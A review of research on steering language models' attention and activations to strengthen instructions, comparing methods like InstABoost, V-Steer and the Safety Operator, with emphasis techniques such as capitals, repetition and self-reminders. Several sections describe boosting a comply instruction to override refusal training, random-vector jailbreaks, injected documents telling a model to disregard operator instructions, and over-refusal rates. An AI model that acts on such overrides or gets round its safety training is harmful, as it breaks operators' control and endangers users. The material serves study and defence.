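Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with ordinary prompting, PASTA, SpotLight and five kinds of latent steering. Latent steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states or removes one. The vector usually comes from examples with and without the desired behaviour. DiffMean, for instance, subtracts the average hidden state of one group from that of the other, and Linear uses the weights of a simple classifier trained to tell the groups apart.

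Latent steering and attention steering partly overlap. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how vectors that steer refusal in Gemma 2 2B change what attention heads pass on. Several heads carried recognisable harmful concepts, while one counteracted the others by removing those concepts.

Of the fifteen tasks, six cover emotions, four test whether a model can act as if it seeks power or wealth, two use sets of harmful requests, two test question answering and one tests toxic language. The table gives average success rates by type of task. For latent steering, it shows the rate for whichever of the five methods did best on that type.

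| Method | Emotions | Power and wealth | Harmful requests | Questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 16.0% | 0.6% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Instruction only | 69.3% | 86.0% | 0% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Best latent steering | 52.7% | 58.5% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 48.0% |
| PASTA | 82.3% | 88.5% | 0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| SpotLight | 92.7% | 79.0% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| InstABoost | 88.0% | 92.5% | 59.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% |

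SpotLight did better than InstABoost on emotions, and Linear did better on harmful requests. The abstract of *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*, in the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore overstates the results when it claims that InstABoost matches or outperforms all the other methods.

InstABoost has the highest average success rate when every task counts equally, at 80.1%, compared with 70.2% for SpotLight, 67.9% for PASTA and 63.3% for the instruction alone. But most of its lead over SpotLight comes from the two sets of harmful requests. On the other thirteen tasks, the averages are 83.5% for InstABoost, 80.5% for SpotLight, 78.3% for PASTA and 73.0% for the instruction alone. Each emotion task has only 50 questions, so the margin of error on a single result can exceed 12 points.

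The comparison may also understate PASTA. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of InstABoost and SpotLight but kept PASTA at its original setting.

InstABoost also improved results in other models. In Gemma 7B, it raised the average for emotions from 88.7% with the instruction alone to 99.0%. In Qwen2.5 7B, it raised success on open-ended questions about seeking power from 54% to 98%. All these tests used short, easily understood instructions, and Guardieiro and colleagues leave longer and more abstract ones to future work.

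The paper's main table wrongly gives identical latent steering results for DiffMean and PCDiff, a method based on the main direction of difference between paired examples. In the appendix, PCDiff succeeded on 5% of the emotion prompts and DiffMean on 52.7%, while on power and wealth PCDiff reached 58.5% and DiffMean 1.5%. The main table lists the correct PCDiff results under the name of a third method, PCAct. The error doesn't affect the comparison with InstABoost, which beat both methods on every type of task. The 2025 results for Qwen include an impossible accuracy of −1.00, so small differences in these tables don't mean much.

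### Fluency and over-focus

A steered model can pass a test for anger or sadness while writing badly or ignoring the question, so Guardieiro and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate fluency from 0 to 2. They tuned each method for the highest success rate that kept average fluency at 1 or above on the held-out examples.

On the emotion tasks, InstABoost averaged 1.74 for fluency, almost the same as the instruction alone (1.76). PASTA averaged 1.81, SpotLight 1.42 and DiffMean 1.20. SpotLight's higher success rate on emotions came with less fluent writing. Fluency fell sharply when the researchers increased the strength of latent steering on AdvBench. They suggest that adding a vector pushes the model into internal states it never encountered in training. InstABoost only changes how the model combines value vectors it has already computed, although a strong enough boost could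 still produce unusual combinations.

Text can score well on fluency and still be over-focused, because the fluency judge doesn't assess whether it answers the question. Guardieiro and colleagues therefore added a relevance score, also from 0 to 2. An answer gets 2 if it tries to provide what the user asked for, even if it is wrong, and 1 if it only repeats the topic. It gets 0 if it ignores the request or only says that the model can't answer.

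One of SpotLight's sample answers clearly shows over-focus. The question is whether the model would fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician to take over his position, and the instruction is to answer as if it were seeking power. The steered model replies, "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power." It copied part of the instruction into its answer instead of following it.

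Samples from Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that InstABoost only reduces the over-focus of earlier attention methods, although they conclude that it avoids the problem. In one sample, the model is asked for the world's longest river and instructed to express sadness. With InstABoost, the printed passage is a lament for everything the world has lost and never names a river. SpotLight's sample has the same fault. With the instruction alone or with PASTA, the answer sounds sad and names the Nile.

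The toxicity task has a different weakness, which is that a non-toxic refusal counts as a success. In the printed example, the model refuses to complete the sentence both with the instruction alone and with InstABoost. The 62% success rate therefore doesn't show how often the model wrote a polite continuation.

### Why InstABoost can steer every head

Zhang and colleagues found that applying PASTA to every head did worse than no steering. InstABoost works when applied to every head, so it needs no search for which heads to steer. As with SpotLight, the most likely reason for the difference is that InstABoost's boost is weaker. It multiplies the odds of the marked text by at most 20, while PASTA multiplies them by 100.

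The difference is large in a head with a strong sink. In the earlier example, where a head gave 80% of its attention to the sink and 15% to other text, PASTA raised the instruction's share from 5% to 84%. InstABoost at its strongest setting would leave 41% on the sink, 51% on the instruction and 8% on other text. With a factor of 5, the shares would be 67%, 21% and 12%. At this milder setting, the head still gives most of its attention to the sink, and other text keeps most of its original share. If every head in the model changes at once, this remaining attention may let the model read the rest of the prompt.

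Tuning probably also helped. Guardieiro and colleagues could reduce the factor if the model's writing became incoherent, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept PASTA's factor fixed in their main experiments.

The tasks also differ in how much they depend on context. In PASTA's JSON task, the answer was in a biography, so losing attention to the biography led directly to wrong answers. A model can, however, sound angry or ambitious without attending closely to the question. InstABoost might therefore cause more damage on PASTA's tasks than it did on these fifteen.

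### Using the boost against refusal

Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on two sets of harmful requests, from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, by giving Llama 3 8B an instruction to comply and boosting it. The instruction alone never worked, but with InstABoost the success rate was 59.4%. Boosting strengthens whatever instruction the user marks, so it can support a safety instruction or help override safety training. It requires control over the model's internal computations, so someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it.

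PASTA and SpotLight had almost no effect on these requests. SpotLight may have been too weak, since even its highest tested target raises a 10% share of attention only to 25%, far less than InstABoost can. PASTA is stronger within a head, but it steers only selected heads and may have missed some that matter for refusal.

Because the prompt stays the same, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a drop in attention during an ordinary jailbreak. But boosting the instruction to comply also reduces attention to everything else, including the request and the chat template tokens. If a head originally puts 10% of its attention on the instruction, a factor of 20 cuts the share for everything else from 90% to 31%. Boosting an unrelated instruction of the same length would show whether this loss of attention is enough to stop a refusal.

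Another reason for caution is that a control in the 2025 version, which added a random vector to Llama 3's hidden states, succeeded on 82.5% of the harmful requests, more than any method designed for the purpose. Since a random vector contains no instruction to comply, either almost any strong disturbance can stop this model from refusing, or the scorer counted damaged text as harmful. The model's fluency on AdvBench fell to 1.06, close to the minimum the researchers allowed.

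In Qwen2.5, by contrast, random vectors had almost no effect on refusals. Their success rates were 0% on AdvBench and 2% on JailbreakBench, compared with 7% and 15% for the instruction alone and 85% and 70% for InstABoost. Random disturbance therefore does not explain the boost's effect in Qwen2.5, although fluency fell from almost 2 to about 1.2.

The success rate is also hard to interpret because the scorer, Llama Guard 3, labels responses safe or unsafe and doesn't measure whether they give useful help with the request. In one printed example, a user asks for a tutorial on breaking into a bank's database, and the model steered with InstABoost replies with a single sentence claiming to be a criminal who wants to do so. In another, the user asks for a blog post promoting eating disorders, and the model says that it is a young person considering one. Both responses fail to do what the user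 asked, though neither is a refusal. The paper doesn't report how Llama Guard labelled them. If it often labels such responses unsafe, the 59.4% success rate includes many responses that don't do what the user asked.

These responses also look like over-focus, since the model addresses the topic of the request but not what the user wants. A stricter scorer such as StrongREJECT would distinguish them from real compliance.

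InstABoost's success rate on the same two sets of requests in Llama 3 also fell from 78.1% in the 2025 version of the paper to 59.4% in the later version. Over the same revision, fluency on AdvBench rose from 1.67 to 1.85. A milder boost would explain both changes, but the published tables don't give the boost factor used for each task.

### Using attention to build steering vectors

Attention can also improve latent steering by helping to locate a concept inside the model. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) starts with 400 prompts and adds a prefix to half of them, such as an instruction to act like someone who is afraid of marriage. It then learns a vector that separates the hidden states of the two halves.

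It is difficult to decide which token's hidden state to use. Earlier work usually chose one token near the end of the prompt and used it in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best choice among the last four tokens, all part of the chat template, depended heavily on the concept. With one of these tokens, the researchers could steer 74.5% of fears and 72.5% of moods. With another, they could steer 10.3% of fears and 99.0% of moods.

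Their method chooses a token separately in each layer, picking whichever of the four attends most to the prefix. Across 512 concepts, this raised the success rate to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the token used in the earlier study. The best fixed token reached 61.3%, so using it for all concepts would have produced less than half of the gain.

A second change raised the success rate above 90%. Davarmanesh and colleagues label each prompt containing the prefix with the chosen token's attention mass on the prefix, so prompts in which the prefix gets little attention count for less. Most methods treat all these prompts as equally good examples of the concept. The new labels don't always help. In Llama 3.1 70B, they lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5% with the original 400 prompts, and were slightly better than ordinary labels only with three times as many prompts.

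The scoring is generous because the researchers tried several steering strengths on each question and kept the best result. A success rate of 90% therefore means that at least one of these strengths worked on 90% of the questions, but a user may not be able to tell in advance which one to use. The researchers also report that the method can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

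## Emphasis through the wording of the prompt

People who use a hosted model can't steer its attention directly, but they can change the prompt, for instance by putting an instruction in capitals, repeating it or moving it closer to the end. Any such change shifts attention to some degree, because the model computes its queries and keys from the tokens. Most studies of wording measure only the model's behaviour, so they can show that a technique works but not that it works by shifting attention.

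### Emphasis marks

Zhang and colleagues tried putting asterisks or quotation marks around the text that PASTA, their steering method, would have emphasised. The table shows how often two early models succeeded.

| Model and marked text | No marks | Asterisks | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, instruction to use JSON | 60.0% | 18.6% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction to change pronouns | 71.8% | 39.1% | 20.6% |
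| LLaMA-7B, sentence that reveals an occupation | 87.4% | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-J, instruction to use JSON | 28.8% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-J, instruction to change pronouns | 39.9% | 41.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-J, sentence that reveals an occupation | 72.8% | 74.1% | 78.6% |

Both are base models, trained only to continue text. In the JSON and pronoun tasks, the marked instruction came last, so the prompt ended with a closing mark. After a closing quotation mark, more narrative may be more likely than an answer. In the occupation task, the marks surrounded the first sentence of a biography. They couldn't spoil the format of the answer there, because the score depended only on which of 28 occupations got the highest probability.

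Chat models are trained to answer requests, and their chat template places tokens between the closing mark of the user's prompt and the answer. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to current models.

The overall formatting of a prompt seems to matter little in newer models. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules for writing an essay. In 28 of 30 comparisons, the share of rules the models followed changed by less than 3 percentage points when Eliav wrote the rules in markdown (which uses symbols for headings, bullets and bold text) instead of plain text. The two exceptions were a gain of 5.1 points and a loss of 4.8. But Eliav formatted every rule the same way, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of marking a single instruction.

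### Capital letters

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured attention as well as behaviour. They tested nine text models and four that also accept images. Seven of the text models answer directly: two from Meta's Llama 3 family, two from Google's Gemma family, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The other two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, reason before they answer.

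The researchers took questions with known answers, changed only the letter case of the correct answer, and measured the attention mass on that answer in the final layer, averaged over all heads. They left out the system prompt and special tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, so that an attention sink at the start marker would not distort the figures. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Alternating case switches between capital and small letters within a word.

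| Model | Attention: normal | Attention: capitals | Attention: alternating | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: capitals | Accuracy: alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 29.8% | 44.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 39.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.6% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 52.7% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
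| Average of all seven | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 30.3% | 38.6% | 25.7% |

Capitals raised attention and accuracy in all seven models. Alternating case usually attracted more attention than capitals but lowered accuracy in six of the seven. Dillitzer and colleagues found that alternating case also changed the model's hidden states more than capitals did. A head that attends strongly to a word in alternating case passes on more of that word's value vectors, but those vectors may contain less usable information.

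The gain from capitals on MMLU-Pro is hard to attribute to attention, because the capitals marked the correct option and a model could do better simply by choosing the option that looked different. Putting a wrong option in capitals would show how much of the gain came from this hint. The gain was smaller on SQuADv2, where the answer is a phrase in a passage rather than one of several options. Capitals more than doubled the average attention on the answer there, from 0.9% to 2.0%, but the models' score for overlap with the correct wording rose by only about 1.3 points.

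Unusual capitals can also split a word into more tokens, which could raise the word's total attention mass even if no single token received more attention. Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this explanation because the effect appeared with several kinds of tokenizer, but all of these could split unusual spellings into more tokens.

They also conclude that reasoning protects text models from the effect, since capitals barely changed attention or accuracy in the two reasoning models. The evidence for this is weak. Both models scored far below chance on a multiple-choice science test (6.8% and 0.9%), so there was probably a problem with how they gave their answers. The researchers also measured attention before the model generated its first token, before any reasoning had taken place. The answer also received very little attention in these models even without capitals. On the science test,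 capitals raised its share from 0.6% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a larger proportional increase than in Qwen2.5 7B (6.1% to 8.3%).

Putting the target text in capitals raised Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on a coding test from 11.9% to 17.0%. Writing the whole prompt in lowercase produced the same success rate with almost no change in attention. None of the experiments put an instruction in capitals, so they don't show whether doing so makes a model more likely to follow it.

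### Stronger wording

A writer can also emphasise an instruction by phrasing it more forcefully. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested the wording of policies in files that guide AI programming agents. Claude Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and with conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference.

Models differ in how much they respond to such wording. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied about equally often with "must", "should" and "recommend", but Grok and DeepSeek complied much less with the weaker verbs. Stricter wording can also reduce compliance. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested system prompt constraints at three levels of strictness and found average compliance of 78.3%, 93.2% and 85.0%. At the strictest level, DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6%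 to 41.1%.

These are all measurements of compliance. Wording changes an instruction's meaning as well as any attention it attracts, so attention is not needed to explain a stronger effect from "must" than from "should".

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) included a control for this problem. It gave five models two competing directives and put extra text in front of one of them. With no extra text, the models followed that directive 3.8% of the time. An appeal to hierarchy raised the rate to 55.1%, and meaningless placeholder text in the same position raised it to 26.3%. Some of the effect therefore comes from making the directive longer or more noticeable, which is consistent with a role for attention.

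### Self-reminders

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put reminders to act responsibly before and after the user's message. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful requests. These self-reminders cut the attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% in ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), from 20.0% to 4.7% in GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% in Llama 2 13B. The rate for ChatGPT without the defence was high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on it more than 20% of the time.

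In Vicuna 13B, which had little safety training, the reminders reduced the jailbreak success rate only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder helps mainly when the model has already learned the values it refers to. They didn't measure attention, so it's unclear whether the reminders work by adding a cue to refuse, drawing attention away from the jailbreak text, or both. Testing neutral text of the same length in the same two places would help separate these effects.

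Placing reminders both before and after the message worked best, and a single reminder worked better before the message than after it. If closeness to the answer mattered most, the later reminder would probably have worked better. Xie and colleagues suggest that models often receive prompts that begin by setting the context for what follows.

The reminders did little harm to performance on most standard language tests, though accuracy on one fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. They mostly withstood two handwritten attacks that told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions. They were much less effective against a multi-step attack meant to extract email addresses. For common addresses, that attack worked 80.0% of the time, down from 93.2% without the reminders.

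A later test found worse side effects. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried self-reminders on Llama 3.1 8B against nine attacks, which then succeeded 6.4% of the time on average. But the model refused 22% of harmless requests, up from 8% without the reminders, and was less accurate on ordinary tasks. *PANDAS* (2025) found that self-reminders became less effective as the input grew longer, as we would expect if the extra text diluted attention to the reminder.

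### Repeating the prompt

If a prompt lists the answer options before the question, the causal mask prevents the tokens in the options from attending to the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) therefore gave models the whole prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy could attend to the entire first copy.

The experiments covered seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gain didn't come from length alone. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, which fits the explanation based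 on the causal mask.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models often start their reasoning by restating the prompt, which already gives them a second copy. They measured accuracy on questions, not compliance with instructions, and left the analysis of attention to future work.

Repetition can also improve compliance. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI agents to follow a procedure, such as opening each file individually, and checked their logs to see whether they did. The agents followed the same instruction 26% of the time when it appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when Shin repeated it. Across the experiment, the content of the instruction explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance, and its position explained 8.9%.

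Studies that do measure attention to repeated text have mixed results. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) divided the attention on earlier occurrences of a word by the amount those occurrences would get if attention were spread evenly. The ratio was above 1 in most models, but among the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models it fell with size and was below 1 in the largest. Larger models may therefore use repetition in ways that simply measuring attention to the earlier copies would miss.

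### Placing an instruction near the end

A model can gradually stop following an instruction as its answer grows longer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) found evidence that lost attention contributes to this. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B generated 2,048 tokens with a system prompt instructing it to answer only in French. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In the 1.5B version, however, extra attention also caused a form of over-focus in which the model started writing about the instruction itself. The share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

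Moving an instruction closer to where it applies might help in a similar way without access to the model's internals. *MGAL* (2026), a long-document test, found that models filled in missing sentences more accurately when the instructions were closer to the gap. The end of the prompt was not always the best position, because some gaps came near the beginning of the document.

The evidence doesn't favour any one position in a list of instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early instructions more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better with later ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found no consistent relationship between position and compliance.

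Whether instructions work better in the system prompt or the user's message also depends on the model. Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash. It made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. None of these placement studies shows that one position worked better because it received more attention.

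### Anyone who can write in the prompt can add emphasis

An attention logit depends on the vectors of two tokens, and the calculation has no separate term for who wrote them. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the system prompt, which it can recognise from the chat template tokens. Capitals, reminders and repetition do not identify the writer in this way, because a user can add them to a message and a stranger can add them to a web page or email that the model will read.

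In some tests, emphasis worked better in the user's message than in the system prompt. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave six models conflicting constraints and guidance about which one had priority. Explicitly marking the constraints raised average obedience from 32% to 62% when the guidance was in the system prompt, and from 35% to 70% when it was in the user's message. With the constraints marked, all six models obeyed more often when the guidance was in the user's message. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), an instruction to be careful reduced risky choices by 12.3 points in the user's message and by 4.6 points in a position with higher priority.

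Attackers and defenders can use the same phrasing. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares several defences adapted from prompt injection, including one that tells the model to disregard instructions in the user's message. An attacker can inject a document that tells the model to disregard the operator's instructions.

An operator controls the prompt's layout and can put text on both sides of a user's message or repeat an instruction after a long document. But an attacker with white-box access can search for text, such as a GCG suffix, that dominates the tokens before the answer more strongly than insistent instructions do.

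## Steering when instructions conflict or refusals are excessive

Methods such as InstABoost and SpotLight strengthen whichever instruction someone marks. They have no rule for handling a user message that contradicts the system prompt, and strengthening a safety instruction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Three methods published in 2026 partly address these problems. V-Steer weakens one instruction while strengthening another, the Safety Operator adjusts an instruction so that it affects harmful requests more than harmless ones, and DIRECTER cancels steering that would move the model's output too far from normal.

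### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions by priority. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the user's current message, the earlier conversation and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower source only where it doesn't conflict with a higher one.

Developers mostly teach this order through training, with mixed success. On IHEval, a benchmark that includes conflicts between these sources, Llama 3.1 8B scores 56% when the instructions agree and 11% when they conflict.

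Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, measure which instruction has more influence by splitting up the logit of the first token that the model is about to write. In each head, an earlier token j contributes:

contribution of j = a_j × (v_j · u)

Here a_j is the attention weight on token j, v_j is that token's value vector, and u is the direction in which the head's output raises the predicted token's logit. Summing the contributions of a span's tokens gives the span's influence through that head. The sum covers only direct effects on the logit, not what later layers do with the head's output.

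### Why extra attention can fail

Boosting attention changes a_j but not the content of v_j. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to answer in English, not French, while the user asks for French. In some head, the value vectors of the system instruction might mainly represent French, because the instruction mentions it. The table gives invented numbers for such a head, where a positive content score means a push towards English.

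| Text | Attention | Content score | Contribution | With five times the attention on the system instruction | With V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.2 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.70 |
| User's instruction | 0.3 | −2 | −0.60 | −0.33 | −0.15 |
| Other text | 0.5 | +1 | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.50 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.30 | −0.61 | −0.35 |

The boost raises the system instruction's share of attention from 20% to 56%, but the head then pushes twice as hard towards French.

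V-Steer edits the value vectors instead. It multiplies those of the higher-priority text by 3.5 and those of the lower-priority text by 0.25, in heads where the lower-priority text contributes more to the predicted token. This doesn't help in the example either, because V-Steer changes the length of a value vector but not its direction. If a vector from the higher-priority text contributes to the wrong output, scaling it up increases that contribution. Zeng and colleagues didn't test how often this happens in real heads.

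V-Steer's advantage probably comes from avoiding the softmax. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the user's instruction, 1% to the system instruction and 9% to other text, multiplying the first two weights by 0.25 and 3.5 leaves 22.5%, 3.5% and 9%, which add up to 35%. Attention steering has to rescale these to 100%, so the user's instruction still gets 64%. V-Steer doesn't rescale, so the user's contribution falls to a quarter of its original size. With the same factors, both methods give the head's output the same mix of content, but V-Steer can also weaken the whole output of a head that the wrong instruction dominates.

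### What V-Steer achieved

The main tests use the *Control Illusion* benchmark, which puts one constraint in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user's message requires fewer than five. The table shows how often models followed the system prompt when both messages also described the task. The detailed versions surround the same constraints with longer text.

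| Model and version | No steering | Sentence stressing the constraint | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed | 7.3% | 18.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, detailed | 8.8% | 8.7% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, detailed | 4.3% | 25.3% | 83.5% |

PASTA's attention reweighting reached 58% to 79% on this benchmark and did worse than V-Steer in every setting. Zeng and colleagues applied it either to the heads that V-Steer selects or to all heads, and tuned it with the same budget as V-Steer. They didn't test SpotLight or InstABoost.

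Choosing the right heads mattered. On one version of the test with Llama 3.1 8B, steering the selected heads scored 83.5%. Steering every head scored 83.9% but raised the share of repetitive, broken answers from 0.02% to 0.29%. Steering a random half of the heads scored 58.6%, and steering only the heads that V-Steer leaves alone scored 5.4%, slightly less than no steering.

The IHEval results are more mixed. V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall score from 11% to 38%, or to 48% with a written reminder of the hierarchy, compared with 46.5% for a training method called HieraCRO. V-Steer did best on rules about the form of an answer, scoring 71% compared with 65% for the best trained model. On the safety tasks, such as keeping an access code secret, it scored 39%, or 54% with the reminder, while the best trained model scored 85.5%. Very strong steering can also inflate the safety score, because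 an attack fails if the model's output becomes gibberish.

V-Steer therefore seems more useful for enforcing an operator's formatting rules than for stopping attacks. It scored zero on tasks with instructions injected into tool outputs, and 11% when Zeng and colleagues added the reminder. But Llama 3.1 8B also scored zero on those tasks when the instructions agreed, so these tasks are a poor test of steering.

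### Adjusting a safety instruction in both directions

Safety instructions can make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested a one-sentence instruction to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. It cut the share of harmful requests that Gemma 3 1B answered from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 11.6% to 19.6%. With a 275-word instruction, the model answered 4.6% of the harmful requests and refused 44.6% of the harmless ones.

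They argue that PASTA, SEKA and InstABoost can't solve this because they only strengthen an instruction. SpotLight stops adding attention once the instruction has enough, but it never reduces an instruction's effect below its normal level. A factor below 1 would let these methods weaken an instruction, but deciding when to use one is harder, because a fixed factor applies equally to harmful and harmless requests.

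Their alternative is to optimise the instruction itself. They compare two versions of the vector that enters a feed-forward layer at the last token before the answer, one computed with the safety instruction (x_with) and one without it (x_without). The instruction's strength is:

λ = (x_with · x_without) / (x_without · x_without)

If the vector is (2, 0) without the instruction and (3, 1) with it, λ is 6/4, or 1.5. The safety operator is the matrix that turns the first vector into the second. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors along a given direction, and λ is the safety operator's only eigenvalue that can differ from 1. Dherin and colleagues describe λ as the counterpart, for safety instructions, of the dominance score that Ben-Tov and colleagues use for adversarial suffixes.

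The objective rewards a large λ on harmful requests and penalises any departure from 1 on harmless ones:

loss = −(average of λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

The constant ρ sets the balance between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With a small ρ, the optimised instructions reduced the success rate of harmful requests to below 2% but made the model refuse more than half of the harmless ones. With a very large ρ, both rates stayed close to those of the original instruction.

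This relationship suggests that λ affects refusal, although λ is only an indirect measure of it. It tracks growth along the vector the model would have had without the instruction, not movement towards refusal. It also misses changes perpendicular to that vector, so λ is still 1 if the instruction turns (2, 0) into (2, 1). Dherin and colleagues report that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction in practice, with a cosine above 0.9. But by their formula, an instruction with λ = 1 still shifts the vector by 48% of its length at a cosine of 0.9, and by 14% at 0.99.

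### Results on harmful and harmless requests

The researchers tried four ways of changing the instruction. One replaced all its token vectors with freely adjustable ones. The other three kept the original instruction and added adjustable vectors, unrestricted tokens or fairly readable text. The researchers also tested an earlier method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which trains a classifier to recognise refusal and adjusts the instruction's vectors accordingly. The table shows the highlighted best result for each approach on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test requests.

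| Instruction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Original sentence | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| All vectors replaced | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Original plus vectors | 9.1% | 20.9% |
| Original plus unrestricted tokens | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Original plus readable text | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| DRO | 8.9% | 10.7% |

Replacing all the vectors improved both rates by about 4 points, or four requests of each kind. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but they account only for random variation in the model's answers, not for the choice of requests. Picking the best of several versions by their test scores also inflates the result. However, 10 of the 11 versions that had improved both rates on a separate set did so again on the test set.

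Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that DRO beat the new method on both measures, but point out that DRO's gains were less dependable. Only 64% of its promising versions improved both rates on the test set, compared with 91% for the versions with all vectors replaced.

The measure of excessive refusal also depends on what counts as harmless. Dherin and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests, such as one for a program that encrypts a user's files, which they paired with a request for ransomware. Refusing some of the borderline requests may be reasonable.

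The improvements carried over poorly to XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words. With the original sentence, Gemma refused 44% of the harmless requests. All 11 versions with replaced vectors raised this rate, typically by about 9 percentage points. Of the 11 versions with unrestricted tokens, 7 reduced refusals, but only 3 of those also reduced the number of harmful answers. An instruction optimised on one set of requests may therefore need retesting on the requests a system actually gets.

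Longer instructions caused more trouble. Adjusting all of the roughly 380 token vectors in the long instruction increased refusals of harmless requests by 17 to 45 points in six of the eight versions tested.

### Cancelling steering that goes too far

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) introduces DIRECTER, which keeps or rejects the effect of steering at each token, mainly to prevent over-focus. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the marked instruction by 100, which also multiplies their attention logits by 100. A token with a logit of 0.5 ends up at 50 and usually gets almost all of the attention, while one with a logit of −0.5 falls to −50 and gets none.

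This is a drastic edit, and changing the factor hardly alters it. Accuracy stayed about the same for factors from 10 to 100,000, so DIRECTER controls the strength of steering through the number of layers it edits.

For each new token, the model computes its normal probabilities, then computes them again with all layers steered. DIRECTER accepts the steered prediction if the new top token's normal probability is at least half that of the original top token. For example, if three tokens have normal probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, steering can change the choice from the first to the second, but not to the third. After each rejection, DIRECTER steers half as many layers, dropping those with the least influence. If the rejections continue, it eventually uses the normal prediction.

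If the runner-up has less than half the top token's probability, no change could pass the test, so DIRECTER skips steering and saves computation. Steering can therefore change a token only where an alternative was already fairly likely. This protects the rest of the answer, but it also prevents DIRECTER from correcting a mistake to which the model gives a high probability, or from directly reversing a refusal whose opening word has a probability of 95%.

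Kang and Kim compared it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the model had to solve a maths problem and give the answer in JSON, and they scored the format and the answer separately.

| Method | IFEval, all instructions followed | Maths, correct format | Maths, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
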